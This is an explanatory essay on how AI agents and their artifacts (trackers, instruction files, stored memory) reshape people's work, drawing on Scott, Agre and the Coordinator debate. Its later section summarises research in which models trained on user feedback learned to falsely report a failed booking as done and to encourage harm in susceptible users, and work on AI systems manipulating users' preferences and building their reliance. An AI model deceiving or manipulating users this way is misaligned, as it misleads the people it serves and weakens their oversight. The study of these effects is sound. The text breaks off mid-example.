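# AI agents that reshape people's work so that the agent can read it

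## How an agent makes work readable to itself

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, files and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. People use agents to write software, search inboxes, fill in spreadsheets and prepare documents. Agents do this work better when the related material is written down and organized, so agents, their users and their makers create files such as instructions, lists, forms and stored notes. People may then adjust their own work to fit these files.

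The files improve legibility, which is how easily a given reader can read, compare and act on some activity. The political scientist James C. Scott applied the word to states, whose officials wanted standard surnames and land registers so that they could tax people. Here the reader is a machine, and "reading" means only that text enters a model's input. Much of this helps people in the way a good filing system does. But people may lose the ability to manage without the agent, or its formats may come to affect what they decide, without anyone having chosen either outcome.

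### Why an agent needs things written down

An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In the loop that *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model receives some text and generates more until it requests a tool, such as a search of an inbox. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Academic definitions require more than a loop. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which accompany a catalogue of 30 such systems, list little human oversight, planning towards high-level goals, direct action through tools, and the ability to handle vague instructions.

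A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Windows have grown, and Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced one of a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, at ordinary prices. Long tasks still exceed that limit, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes millions of tokens over more than a hundred turns as routine for a single coding session. The software therefore has to drop or summarise earlier material as it works.

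Performance also tends to slip well before the window is full, which engineers call context rot. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four open models difficult search questions and windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the record of a search grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered wrong answers marked as unverified in their own reasoning, with plenty of room left in the window. This happened even on questions that the same model usually got right. Prompting one model to keep searching reduced the share of searches that ended this way on one benchmark only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the record did more, raising another model's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9% when it handed sub-tasks to helper agents that returned only summaries.

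*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points to a different cause. In its experiments, success fell as the number of dependent steps grew. Padding the context with extra text left the rate of decline about the same, and compressing the context made the decline steeper. The compression result seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that even crude deletion of old search results raised their models' scores. But the tasks differed, and compression may do harm when it removes something a later step needs.

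A larger context window still would not carry work from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of Claude Code, its coding agent, begins with an empty window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out more generally that a longer context provides no storage between sessions and no way to pick out what matters from months of history. Unless the model is retrained, an agent can continue earlier work in a new session only by using something stored outside the model.

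Written files help an agent by changing its task as well as by storing information. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of a shopping list, which leaves the shopper's memory unchanged but replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on paper. Similarly, a list of open items lets an agent look down one column instead of searching thousands of emails. People who share the list end up doing the changed task too.

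### The artifacts that result

An agent-readable artifact is a file, tracker, template, schema or stored memory that puts work in a form an agent can use. The main types differ in what they hold and in when their contents reach the model.

| Artifact | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Commands, conventions and rules for a project | At the start of every session |
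| Persistent memory | Notes about a user or project from earlier sessions | Often an index at the start, details on demand |
| Tracker | Items with a status, an owner and a date | When a task concerns those items |
| Template | The outline of a recurring document | When the agent drafts one |
| Schema | The fields a record may have, and their permitted values | When the agent writes or checks a record |
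| Skill | Instructions, scripts and templates for one kind of task | Name and description at the start, the rest when a task matches |

Instruction files are the best documented of these. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one common format, AGENTS.md, which its website describes as a README for agents. A README is the file that introduces a software project to people. The website's sample AGENTS.md includes the commands for installing the project's components and running its tests, and a rule to use single quotation marks around text in the code. Anthropic's documentation advises users to add a line to the equivalent file, CLAUDE.md, when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when they notice they are repeating a correction from the last session. Skills package longer procedures. Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic first developed, keeps each skill in a folder, so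 an agent can have many available while only their short descriptions take up space in the context window.

Small details of form decide whether such a file works. Zhang and colleagues set nine small tasks, each of which required one written rule, and delivered the same rules in eight ways. When the rules were in a file named CLAUDE.md, Claude Code obeyed most of them in all four runs. When the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, it obeyed three of those rules in none of the runs, because the program did not load a file of that name. (Later versions do, if the project has no CLAUDE.md.) No combination of model and software followed the one rule described in the file as having the highest priority.

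### An events team and its tracker

A hypothetical team of five runs an annual conference for a trade association. The members share an inbox and take turns giving updates every Monday. The person in charge of venues keeps a checklist in a notebook.

In January one of them connects an agent to the inbox and asks it to keep track of what is outstanding. The agent searches about two thousand messages and builds a spreadsheet with a row for each item and columns for owner, due date and status (Open, Waiting or Done). She had asked for a list, and the agent chose the columns and statuses. Each morning's session now starts from sixty rows, which fit easily into the agent's context window and carry over the previous day's work.

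In the first weeks, the agent makes mistakes. When a colleague writes that the caterer is probably fine but she is worried about the numbers, it marks catering as Done. Her next message reads "Catering: Waiting, mine, due Friday", and the agent files it correctly. By March, everyone puts one item in each email, with its status in the subject line. People now rarely send messages that cover two matters and express a doubt, though nobody told them to change how they write.

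At the Monday meeting, someone now puts the sheet on the screen, filters it to Open and sorts it by date, and the team works down the rows. The meeting takes twenty-five minutes instead of an hour. The team stops keeping the notebook. When the connection to the inbox fails for a week in May, the team misses two deadlines of the kind it used to catch with the notebook.

In June a volunteer writes that last year's evening reception, in a bar, left several people with nowhere to go, and asks whether this year's could be different. The message has no owner or date and is hardly a task, so the agent doesn't give it a row. The volunteer's coordinator would have brought it up in the old meeting. Now the team never discusses it and books the same bar.

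Anthropic's demonstration *Turn emails into an event tracker* closely resembles the opening of this story. In it, an organiser asks Claude to find replies from about 45 invited speakers and build a tracker from them, including each speaker's audio-visual needs. Claude also adds a category that nobody requested, grading the sessions' technical complexity as high, medium or standard, and recommends the main room for the eight sessions graded high. Because this is a vendor's demonstration, it is not evidence of how organisers respond to such advice.

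The events team's story contains four links, and each can hold without the next:

1. An artifact appears. The agent, or someone acting for its benefit, puts work into a form it can use. Things may stop there, if people ignore the tracker and go on writing rambling emails that the agent sorts well enough.
2. People adapt to it. They write, divide or time their work to suit the artifact. Clear subject lines would serve a human assistant equally well, so a team could adapt and lose nothing if the agent went away.
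3. They come to depend on it. Without the agent they do worse than they did before they had it. Even so, they may take the same decisions they would have taken anyway.
4. It changes what they decide. The team books the bar without having considered the objection.

Evidence for an early link is therefore weak evidence for a later one. A count of instruction files shows that the files exist, but not whether anyone writes differently because of them. The order can also vary. For example, a filter could have hidden the volunteer's message on the first Monday, long before the notebook lapsed.

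### Who starts the change, and who can read the result

In the story, the agent chose the columns, but a user had asked for the list. Responsibility is often divided this way, and in Claude Code it is divided among four parties. Users write CLAUDE.md files. The agent writes its own notes about the user's role and corrections, and about deadlines and decisions that it cannot find in the code. This feature is on by default in local sessions. An employer can place an instruction file on every machine, and developers cannot exclude it with the setting that excludes other such files. Anthropic, the vendor, sets the defaults, the file names and the recommended length (under 200 lines). One command involves three of these parties. The user types it, the agent surveys the project and drafts the instruction file, and the vendor has already decided what kinds of things the draft will cover.

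*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of popular coding agents also recommend keeping such files. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions, picks out recurring workflows and preferences that a team shares, and reorganises the agent's memory accordingly. Customers choose whether a person reviews the changes first. When an agent reshapes a team's records through a feature like this, the behaviour may reflect a product decision more than anything the model worked out for itself.

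In *Your documentation quality is your AI quality now*, Balter (2026) made the same short holiday policy twice in Word, once with proper heading and list styles and once with bold type and hand-typed numbers. The two looked the same on screen. After conversion to plain text, the first had a heading and a list, while the second had a bold sentence and some paragraphs that began with numbers. This structure helps people as well as the agent, because the screen readers that blind people use need it too.

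A file can also serve an agent daily even though few people on the project would want to read it through. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) scored 2,303 instruction files on the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text and plain English starts at 60. The median was about 42 for Claude Code's files and 51 for those of OpenAI's Codex. The scale measures only the length of words and sentences, so a file full of commands may be easier for a programmer to read than its score suggests. Some files also contain text that only people see. Maintainers can leave one another certain comments in a CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code removes before the model receives the file.

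Microsoft's *From 150 Unread to Zero Stress* (2026) describes an inbox agent built by Desi Villanueva, a sales engineer. The agent writes a formatted report for its user and keeps a separate index for itself, which marks each item as open, resolved or snoozed. Later reports leave out resolved items. The user reads the report, where an error in the index would appear only as a missing item.

Some designers and users guard against this by choosing formats that people can read. The developer behind slhck.info (2026) came to prefer written handoff notes to Claude Code's automatic summaries because it was hard to see what a summary had kept and what it had dropped. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its memory in plain text files, which its designers value because people can inspect and edit them, though this protects a team only if someone does inspect them.

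### Dependence, influence and entrenchment

A team depends on an agent if it would do worse without the agent than it did before adopting it. If the events team lost its tracker and went back to hour-long Monday sessions and as many missed deadlines as before, it would have lost only a convenience. The team depends on the tracker if it would now miss more deadlines than it used to, because the notebook has lapsed and the emails leave out people's doubts. Taking the agent away for a few weeks would show whether the team depends on it.

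Dependence is not harmful in itself. A modern hospital may well do worse in a power cut than it did before it had electricity, when the wards had lamps and the staff knew how to work by them. Hospitals still use mains power for its benefits, and they buy generators in case it fails. Dependence on an agent should be judged the same way, by weighing the daily gain against the likelihood of failure and the cost of a fallback.

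The comparison with a power supply fails in one respect, because an agent also sorts the agenda. Influence is the difference that the agent or its formats make to what people decide, beyond carrying out what they asked. Villanueva told the inbox agent that being copied on an email does not count as a request for action, so the agent is following instructions when it ranks such emails low. The events team never asked for requests without a date to be dropped, so dropping them counts as influence. Influence need not be intended, and it can be for the better. For example, a tracker might bring up a request for wheelchair access that people would have forgotten in the old meeting.

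An arrangement is entrenched when its users keep it because of what they would now have to spend or lose by leaving, even if they would no longer choose it. This switching cost can differ greatly between moving to another agent and working without one. Changing agents may be easy, since Claude Code can draw on rival tools' instruction files when it drafts its own, and formats such as AGENTS.md work across many products. But for people who want to work without an agent, no import command can restore the notebook or the habit of going round the table.

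These arrangements can also outlast the reason for them. The programming site Code with Andrea advises developers to split projects into "agent-sized" pieces, each small enough for one session, with written specifications and records of decisions in between, because an agent has only one context window to work with. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. A team that has divided its jobs and trained its newcomers around agent-sized pieces will need longer to adjust than an engineer who can delete an old workaround in an afternoon.

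## Older theories of making work readable to administrators and machines

Long before language models, officials and software designers faced the problem of work that outsiders could not read. James C. Scott's history of state record-keeping, Philip Agre's model of how computer systems reorganise the activities they track, and a dispute over a 1980s office email program each explain part of what an agent may do to the work around it. None of these accounts measures how often the effects occur. They also concern administrators and software that needed information in a fixed form, which language models need much less.

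### States, surnames and forests

Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), began by asking why states have so often been at odds with nomads, runaway slaves and other people who move around. He came to see the campaigns to settle them as attempts to make a society legible, so that officials could more easily tax and conscript people and prevent rebellion. The premodern state knew very little about its subjects' wealth, land or identity, so officials took customs that only local people understood and fitted them to a standard grid that could be recorded and monitored from the centre. One such grid was the cadastral map, which numbers each plot of land and ties it to an owner who must pay the tax.

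Standard forms help people who lack local knowledge. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay that summarises the book, Scott describes a small road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so local people know from the name where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher would not know which one a caller meant. State maps call the road Route 77, a name that means less to local people but lets the dispatcher identify the right road.

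Surnames spread for similar reasons. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Surnames were rarer where state officials were less present. Scott attributes the census's failure largely to foot-dragging by Tuscans, who knew what it was for.

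Keeping a record can also change the thing recorded. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Without any official order to do so, peasants built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century. The events team's emails became clipped in a similar way, though the team had no tax to avoid and its members shared the benefit.

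Scott's best-known example is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. At first the foresters changed only their records. They treated the forest as a source of revenue from timber and firewood, sorted trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class and counted every tree in a sample area. From this they calculated how much to cut each year. Their tables left out most of what peasants took from the forest, such as fruit, leaves for fodder and bark for medicine.

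The foresters then planted new forests to match the tables, with trees of one species and the same age in straight rows. Crews could tend them by following a few simple rules, and for nearly a century they produced timber steadily and cheaply. But the trees were living off soil that the old forest had built up. Without undergrowth and fallen wood, the planted forest had too few of the plants, insects and birds that renew soil. Growth fell steeply, and foresters had to spend heavily on fertiliser, pesticide and bringing animals back.

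The political theorist Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, thinks Scott takes this kind of replanting more seriously than the economist Friedrich Hayek did. Scott's planners reshape society until it is easier to know, and they often learn much of what they need, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain their failures. An agent that builds a tracker to avoid searching two thousand messages every morning does something similar on a very small scale.

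Such schemes leave out what Scott calls *mētis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge that people gain by experience and adjust to circumstances. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) connects it with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot fully put into words. In the events team, the volunteers' coordinator knew which complaints deserved a hearing even when they contained no task. A newcomer who learns the job from the tracker may never pick this up, and would then be less able to manage without the tracker.

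Much of Scott's account does not apply to AI agents. Understanding Society reads it as an argument against authoritarian power rather than against science, since the great disasters required a state that could force its plans on people. An agent has no such power, and five colleagues can delete a spreadsheet. The state also gathered information for its own purposes, whereas an agent usually gathers it for the person who asked. Scott does extend his conclusions to large companies, though he notes that their simplifications must be profitable.

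His account of timing is more relevant. Anyone who judged the planted forest in its first decades would have called it a success, because the tables recorded timber and not the damage to the soil. Similarly, a team notices at once that its Monday meeting is shorter, but notices lost knowledge only when somebody needs it. This delay is a reason to keep checking, but hardly a reason to expect collapse, since other standards, such as the metre and numbered roads, have lasted well.

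### Agre's five stages and the tracker

The computer scientist Agre offers a closer match because the reader in his account is a machine. His *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The surveillance model draws on the experience of secret police and uses images of watching, such as Big Brother. The capture model draws on the ordinary practice of building computer systems, in which designers reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it in real time. A 1990s computer could not see someone borrow a library book, but it could record the loan if every loan involved scanning a bar code.

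Agre called the set of permitted actions and sequences a "grammar of action". *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) divides the method into five stages, each with a counterpart in the events team's tracker.

In the **analysis** stage, a systems analyst studies an activity and reduces it to the things a database will represent and the actions that affect them. In a library, the things include borrowers and books, and the actions include lending a book, returning it and declaring it missing. For the events team, the things are items, owners and dates, and the actions are opening an item, waiting on someone and finishing. The agent chose these while answering a request for a list, without having studied how the team worked, and it provided no place to record a doubt.

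**Articulation** means writing a formal grammar that generates every permitted sequence of actions. The tracker's grammar might be that an item starts as Open, can move between Open and Waiting any number of times, and ends as Done. Under this rule, "Open, Waiting, Open, Done" is a valid history. The agent had to turn "Probably fine, but I'm worried about the numbers" into something else before the item could go on the sheet, because the grammar has no such state. The grammar followed from the choice of three statuses, without anyone on the team writing it out.

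At the **imposition** stage, people have to act in ways that fit the grammar. A library might put a theft detector and a guard at the door so that no book leaves without a recorded loan. The events team has no such enforcement, but its members began to write short emails because the agent filed those correctly, and the Monday meeting then covered only items on the sheet. Agre's definition includes such mild pressure, since it requires only that people be "somehow induced or obligated" to comply.

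**Instrumentation** means installing whatever records the activity, such as bar codes in a library or ledgers in a business. In the events team, the agent does this by reading the inbox each morning. Agre expected this stage to coincide with imposition or follow it, sometimes much later. Here it came first, since the agent was reading the inbox before anyone changed how they wrote. Older software could rarely work in that order. People may find the change harder to notice this way, because nobody announces a new procedure.

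The last stage is **elaboration**, in which people find further uses for the accumulated records. Agre's examples include advice, quality control, surveillance and performance evaluation. The events team already runs its meeting from the sheet, and the association's director could use it to count each member's late items. Something similar happened at UPS, where delivery drivers record their stops on an electronic clipboard. TDU's *Electronic OJS UPS Rolls Out New Spyware*, a page by a reform group within the Teamsters union, reports that the company presented a system built on these records as a way to help dispatch drivers, but that managers also used it to question drivers about their routes. The group opposes the technology, and its report does not show how common the practice was.

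Agre thought system designers faced a trade-off. The more structure a system imposes, the more it can do, but people have to supply that structure by filling in forms, keeping to a controlled vocabulary and fitting their documents to a standard outline. They may refuse, slow down or use the system only superficially. For example, a program that records designers' reasons for their decisions can require so much detail that it delays the design.

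The trade-off applies to agents, except that an agent fills in most of the fields itself. This spares people most of the data entry, which they would notice and complain about, but information is still lost when they stop writing things down or the agent leaves things out.

### The dispute over The Coordinator

The computer scientist Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and their colleagues designed The Coordinator, an email program that drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of acting, for example by requesting or promising. For each message, the sender chose a type of act from a short menu, wrote the content in ordinary words and entered how the message related in time to earlier and expected ones. The program could then follow an exchange from request to commitment to completion, and warn people when something was about to lapse.

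Suchman (1993) argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that these labels carried "an agenda of discipline and control". She objected first to the view of language behind them. Studies of recorded conversation had found that a listener's response helps settle what the speaker meant. A person may therefore have no definite intention when she starts to write, but she still has to choose one from the menu. Suchman compared this to a system of painting that would train artists to follow a simple scheme of primary colours.

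She also objected that the labels created a record that members of an organisation could use to call each other to account. Flores and colleagues had written that the program did best where users were confident of their position and power. Suchman took this to mean that it reproduced an established order and did little to help people work one out together. But field reports she cited described users who took up parts of the program and ignored others, which suggests that the program imposed less discipline in practice than on the designers' diagram.

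In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) accepted Suchman's comparison of The Coordinator's records to a bookkeeper's ledger. Winograd's grandfather had run a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it. This worked until the business grew and both he and the tax authorities needed to know where the money had gone. A company with 10,000 employees could not work if each of them kept accounts in a private format. Winograd argued that explicit categories let people cooperate when they cannot sort out misunderstandings face to face. He denied that the categories were meant to fully describe what people do when they talk.

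Winograd also conceded that the approach had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people would welcome explicit structure where they already used paper forms and resent it where they had relied on email. He agreed that the people whose work the categories describe must help to design them, and that it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures everything that matters. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, held to the premise that people who design such systems are also designing organisational life.

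The events team's tracker is a doubtful case by Winograd's tests, because the team had worked by email and none of its members helped choose the columns. The Coordinator made users choose between "request" and "promise" from a menu, so anyone who disliked the choice knew exactly what to object to. The events team has no such menu, because the agent assigns the categories. Neither Winograd nor Suchman had a controlled comparison. Winograd relied on his experience with systems he had designed, and Suchman relied mainly on theory, so their exchange is more useful for judging when a format is likely to help than for showing how much difference it makes.

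### Whether a better reader removes the need

Suchman asked why computer scientists kept inventing typologies of interaction. Winograd replied that the programs they knew how to build "can only work with fully-rationalized typologies". He and Flores had asked users to label their messages for the same reason. They had said they did not expect a computer to understand speech acts in ordinary language.

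Language models have removed that reason, because they can work out from a rambling email that the sender wants something by Friday, or has half promised it, without anyone choosing a label. If people reshaped their work only because machines read poorly, they should need to do so less as models improve. An agent would then resemble a good secretary more than a tax assessor, and much of what Agre described would be a limitation of older computers. This is a serious objection to applying any of these theories to agents.

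Agre considered an early version of the idea, in which a computer guesses from cues instead of requiring people to act in set ways. One experimental display used a camera to watch passers-by and treated a glance as a sign of interest. Bad guesses did little harm, but the designers found that people wanted clearer cues so they could control what it showed. Agre saw this as the beginnings of a grammar of action. He thought tools that had to guess when a meeting had begun would "probably fail annoyingly".

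Today's models guess far better than that camera did, but people still have a reason to write for the machine when its mistakes matter to them and a plainer message would prevent some. The events team member who saw catering wrongly marked as Done had such a reason. This reason should weaken as errors become rarer, though people may keep writing for the machine where a single mistake would be serious.

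The main reply to the objection is that even an agent that reads very well can use only what someone has written down. The inbox does not contain the caterer's hesitation on the telephone or the venue manager's sense of which suppliers turn up late. Better reading can also give people more reason to record such things, because an agent can use rough notes that older software could not.

Sometimes a decision is also missing from the written record because nobody has made it yet. If the research on conversation that Suchman cites is right, "probably fine" may not yet be a promise or a refusal. No reader can extract a decision that the writer hasn't made, but a status column still has to show one.

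The objection is therefore much stronger against reformatting than against writing things down. Better models should need fewer headings, fixed fields and tidy subject lines, although the experiments on context rot found that models still have trouble with long records. But even a better model cannot use a fact that exists only in someone's head until someone writes it down.

Researchers could test this by giving agents of increasing ability the same tasks and facts, sometimes in loose prose and sometimes in a team's usual format. They would then add, in loose prose, facts that only the team's members had known. If the gain from formatting shrank towards zero as models got stronger but the gain from the added facts did not shrink, people would have little reason to reformat their work but as much reason as before to write it down. If neither gain shrank, the objection would fail.

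It would also be useful to watch what a team does after it gets a much better agent. Its members might go back to writing long emails that express doubt. If they instead kept filling in fields that no longer helped the agent, the cause would be habit, or a meeting that now depends on the sheet, and improving the model further would not change their behavior.

### Help for colleagues, and for supervisors

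Writing work down for an agent often helps people as well. Like the agent, a colleague who has just joined or returned from a long leave can't know what nobody recorded. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound, argued that widely legible information lets people collaborate over long distances and exchange ideas that lead to innovation.

One of Scott's comparisons supports this view. Taking honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony. A modern hive has removable frames, so a beekeeper can inspect it and harvest honey without destroying the colony. The frames are spaced to match the gap that bees naturally leave open. Scott uses the hive to show what legibility means to the person in charge, but it also shows that a legible design can fit existing behaviour and avoid harming those inside it. A tracker whose columns matched the headings in the old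 notebook might do the same for the events team.

Work that outsiders cannot read can also leave people at the mercy of insiders. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong describes tenants in the sixth-century Roman Empire whose landlord, Flavius Apion, had armed men to beat them when they displeased him. The emperor could see little of what happened in the countryside, but this did not free the tenants. Seeing more might not have been enough to help them, since Apion also headed the emperor's bureaucracy. In an office, the one person who knows how venue bookings work is hard to overrule and cannot easily take a holiday. A written procedure can help the rest of the office.

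Scott likewise warns that an outsider with no independent source of information "is liable to be manipulated by that local tracker", meaning a local guide. An agent can end up in the guide's position. Once the events team stops reading its shared inbox, its members know the contents only through the agent's sheet, so the agent can mislead them even by accident.

Newcomers and agents also need written procedures for different lengths of time. A new colleague needs them for a few weeks and then learns from experience and other people, but an agent starts each session afresh and needs them every time. Maintaining documents for the agent can therefore take effort long after newcomers have stopped reading them. It also matters whether the older practice survives alongside the new one. People in Durham can still say "the Guilford Road", but the events team has stopped keeping its notebook.

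Features that help a newcomer can also expose the people who do the work. Scott writes that such schemes aim to make a workforce "more legible—and hence manipulable". A procedure clear enough for a newcomer to follow may be clear enough for an agent to carry out, and a record that helps an absent colleague catch up also lets a manager see who is behind. In *From high tech to human tech*, Agre describes an "empowerment and measurement regime", in which nominally autonomous teams largely replace the conventional hierarchy. Managers can still use such a team's records to supervise it closely, even when it organises its own work.

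Whether legibility mainly helps people or exposes them depends largely on who can use the records and who can refuse to keep them. In a 1994 newsletter preserved by Elon University, Agre observed that some computing had begun to use formal structures more flexibly, partly because certain users had the power to reject systems they found too constraining. The events team has that power over its own spreadsheet, and could agree never to sort it by owner. Its members would have less say if the association's director had set up the agent and required everyone to use it.

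## Why an agent or its maker would reshape a user's work

The events team's tracker could have come about in at least four ways. Sorting the emails into rows may have made the agent's job easier. Training may have rewarded earlier versions of the agent for behaviour that changed users or their messages. The vendor may have built the product to accumulate records because customers with a long stored history seldom leave. Or the agent may have had a goal that was easier to reach if the team relied on it.

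The spreadsheet would look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a law that lets customers take their data elsewhere would make them less dependent on a vendor, but it wouldn't change a habit the agent learned in training.

### Orderly inputs make the task easier

The simplest explanation is that reshaping the work helps the agent complete its task. An orderly list spares the agent a long search through emails and is easier to process with code.

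An agent that works mainly by writing code gains when the user's material already suits a program. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo. The agents wrote programs for essentially every task, including the visual ones, even when they could also use a mouse and keyboard, while the people worked mostly through what they saw on the screen. The agents also had trouble converting between formats that suit programs and formats that suit people.

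When the freelancers used AI to help with steps of their usual routine, the routine stayed much the same and they worked 24.3% faster. When they handed work over to AI, their routines changed markedly and they worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so the tasks or the people may account for part of the difference. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025. Even so, the result suggests that rebuilding a workflow around an agent doesn't always save people time.

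Users often ask for the change themselves. *Working Through Representation* (2026) followed people over time and found that they used agents to regroup and recombine their notes as their understanding developed. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a collection of patterns for working with AI, recommends structuring routine tasks so that an AI can perform them. It also warns that a task handed over this way gets done faster but fits less well with the rest of the job. For example, an agent might book the cheapest room for a workshop, as its row in the tracker requires, without considering that the band for the evening reception will be rehearsing next door.

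If easier tasks were the whole explanation, an agent would stop building trackers wherever they stopped improving its results.

### Training that rewards changing the user

Training makes a model's high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If changing users would raise the score, training can favour behaviour that changes them, even if no developer wanted them to change.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early account of this incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. The paper's main example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Such shifts can be harmless or useful. For example, a collision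 alarm that works well changes its own input data because drivers have fewer collisions.

Krueger and colleagues tested when a learning algorithm would exploit such an opportunity. In one experiment, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess was always zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training adjusted the program based only on its immediate error, and the program kept guessing zero.

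The researchers then added an outer layer of training. It ran many copies of the program side by side, regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and slightly varied their settings. The programs then often made the bad guess, because a copy that accepted a worse score in one round could do better over several. The researchers had kept the same measure of success and changed only how they selected programs.

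They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer layer, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests drifted faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify a shift, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders cause one. To prevent this, they tried context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from changing any one copy. This largely worked in the simple tests, but not in the news simulation.

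An agent's maker could unintentionally favour agents that reshape users' work. Suppose a vendor tries several versions of an email agent and keeps the one that customers correct least often after three months. That version might need fewer corrections either because it reads emails better or because its customers have learned to put one item in each email.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses a harder case, in which the user's standards also change. Most training methods assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In the paper's framework, the score also depends on the person's state of mind (including preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can alter.

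In one example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone once there are at least three steps.

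Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he had started out as a believer, the AI would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

Having the AI plan over a shorter period helps only partly. An AI that gains nothing from tomorrow's interactions has no reason to change the user today. But clickbait works immediately, and the loss of trust it causes shows up only over a longer period.

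The events team's tracker raises the same difficulty. In January, a team member might object that it has nowhere to record doubts. By June, she may have come to think of her work as a list of dated items and give the tracker the highest rating. Her rating would be sincere, but using the tracker would have helped produce it.

Designers can deliberately shift people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's choices between outputs, and relies on an assumption about how those choices reflect what people value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training participants to choose in the assumed way made their choices fit the assumption significantly better. Changes to the interface had less consistent effects. The purpose was benign, because models learn what people want more accurately from choices that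 fit the assumption.

In the closest test on a language model that uses tools, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, and the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to rate the model lower if it told them. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

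In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety training reduced the harm only a little.

These results show that user feedback can teach a model to manage its users, but not that it teaches an agent to reorganise an office, since the conversations lasted one or two exchanges and language models played the users.

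Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a theory of longer relationships. An adviser can only send messages, and the person follows its advice some fraction of the time. That fraction, the person's reliance, changes after each round:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.1 for η and 0.05 for δ, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 18.5% after two and about 26% after three. The rate levels off at two thirds.

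An adviser that earns approval in every round can put some of its effort into building reliance, which benefits it only later. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. The threshold depends on the example, but a safety test with short sessions could miss behaviour that appears in long ones. Persistent memory adds to this concern because it links many sessions into one relationship. Resetting the memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but it does not restore what the person has already lost.

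Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. Competent users do this often, so the model may overstate how much control they give up.

### When leaving becomes costly

A vendor can gain from stored work regardless of what its model has learned. Suppose the events team's sponsorship manager uses one agent, and another option would save her 2 hours a week. She looks 26 weeks ahead, so switching would save her 52 hours over that period.

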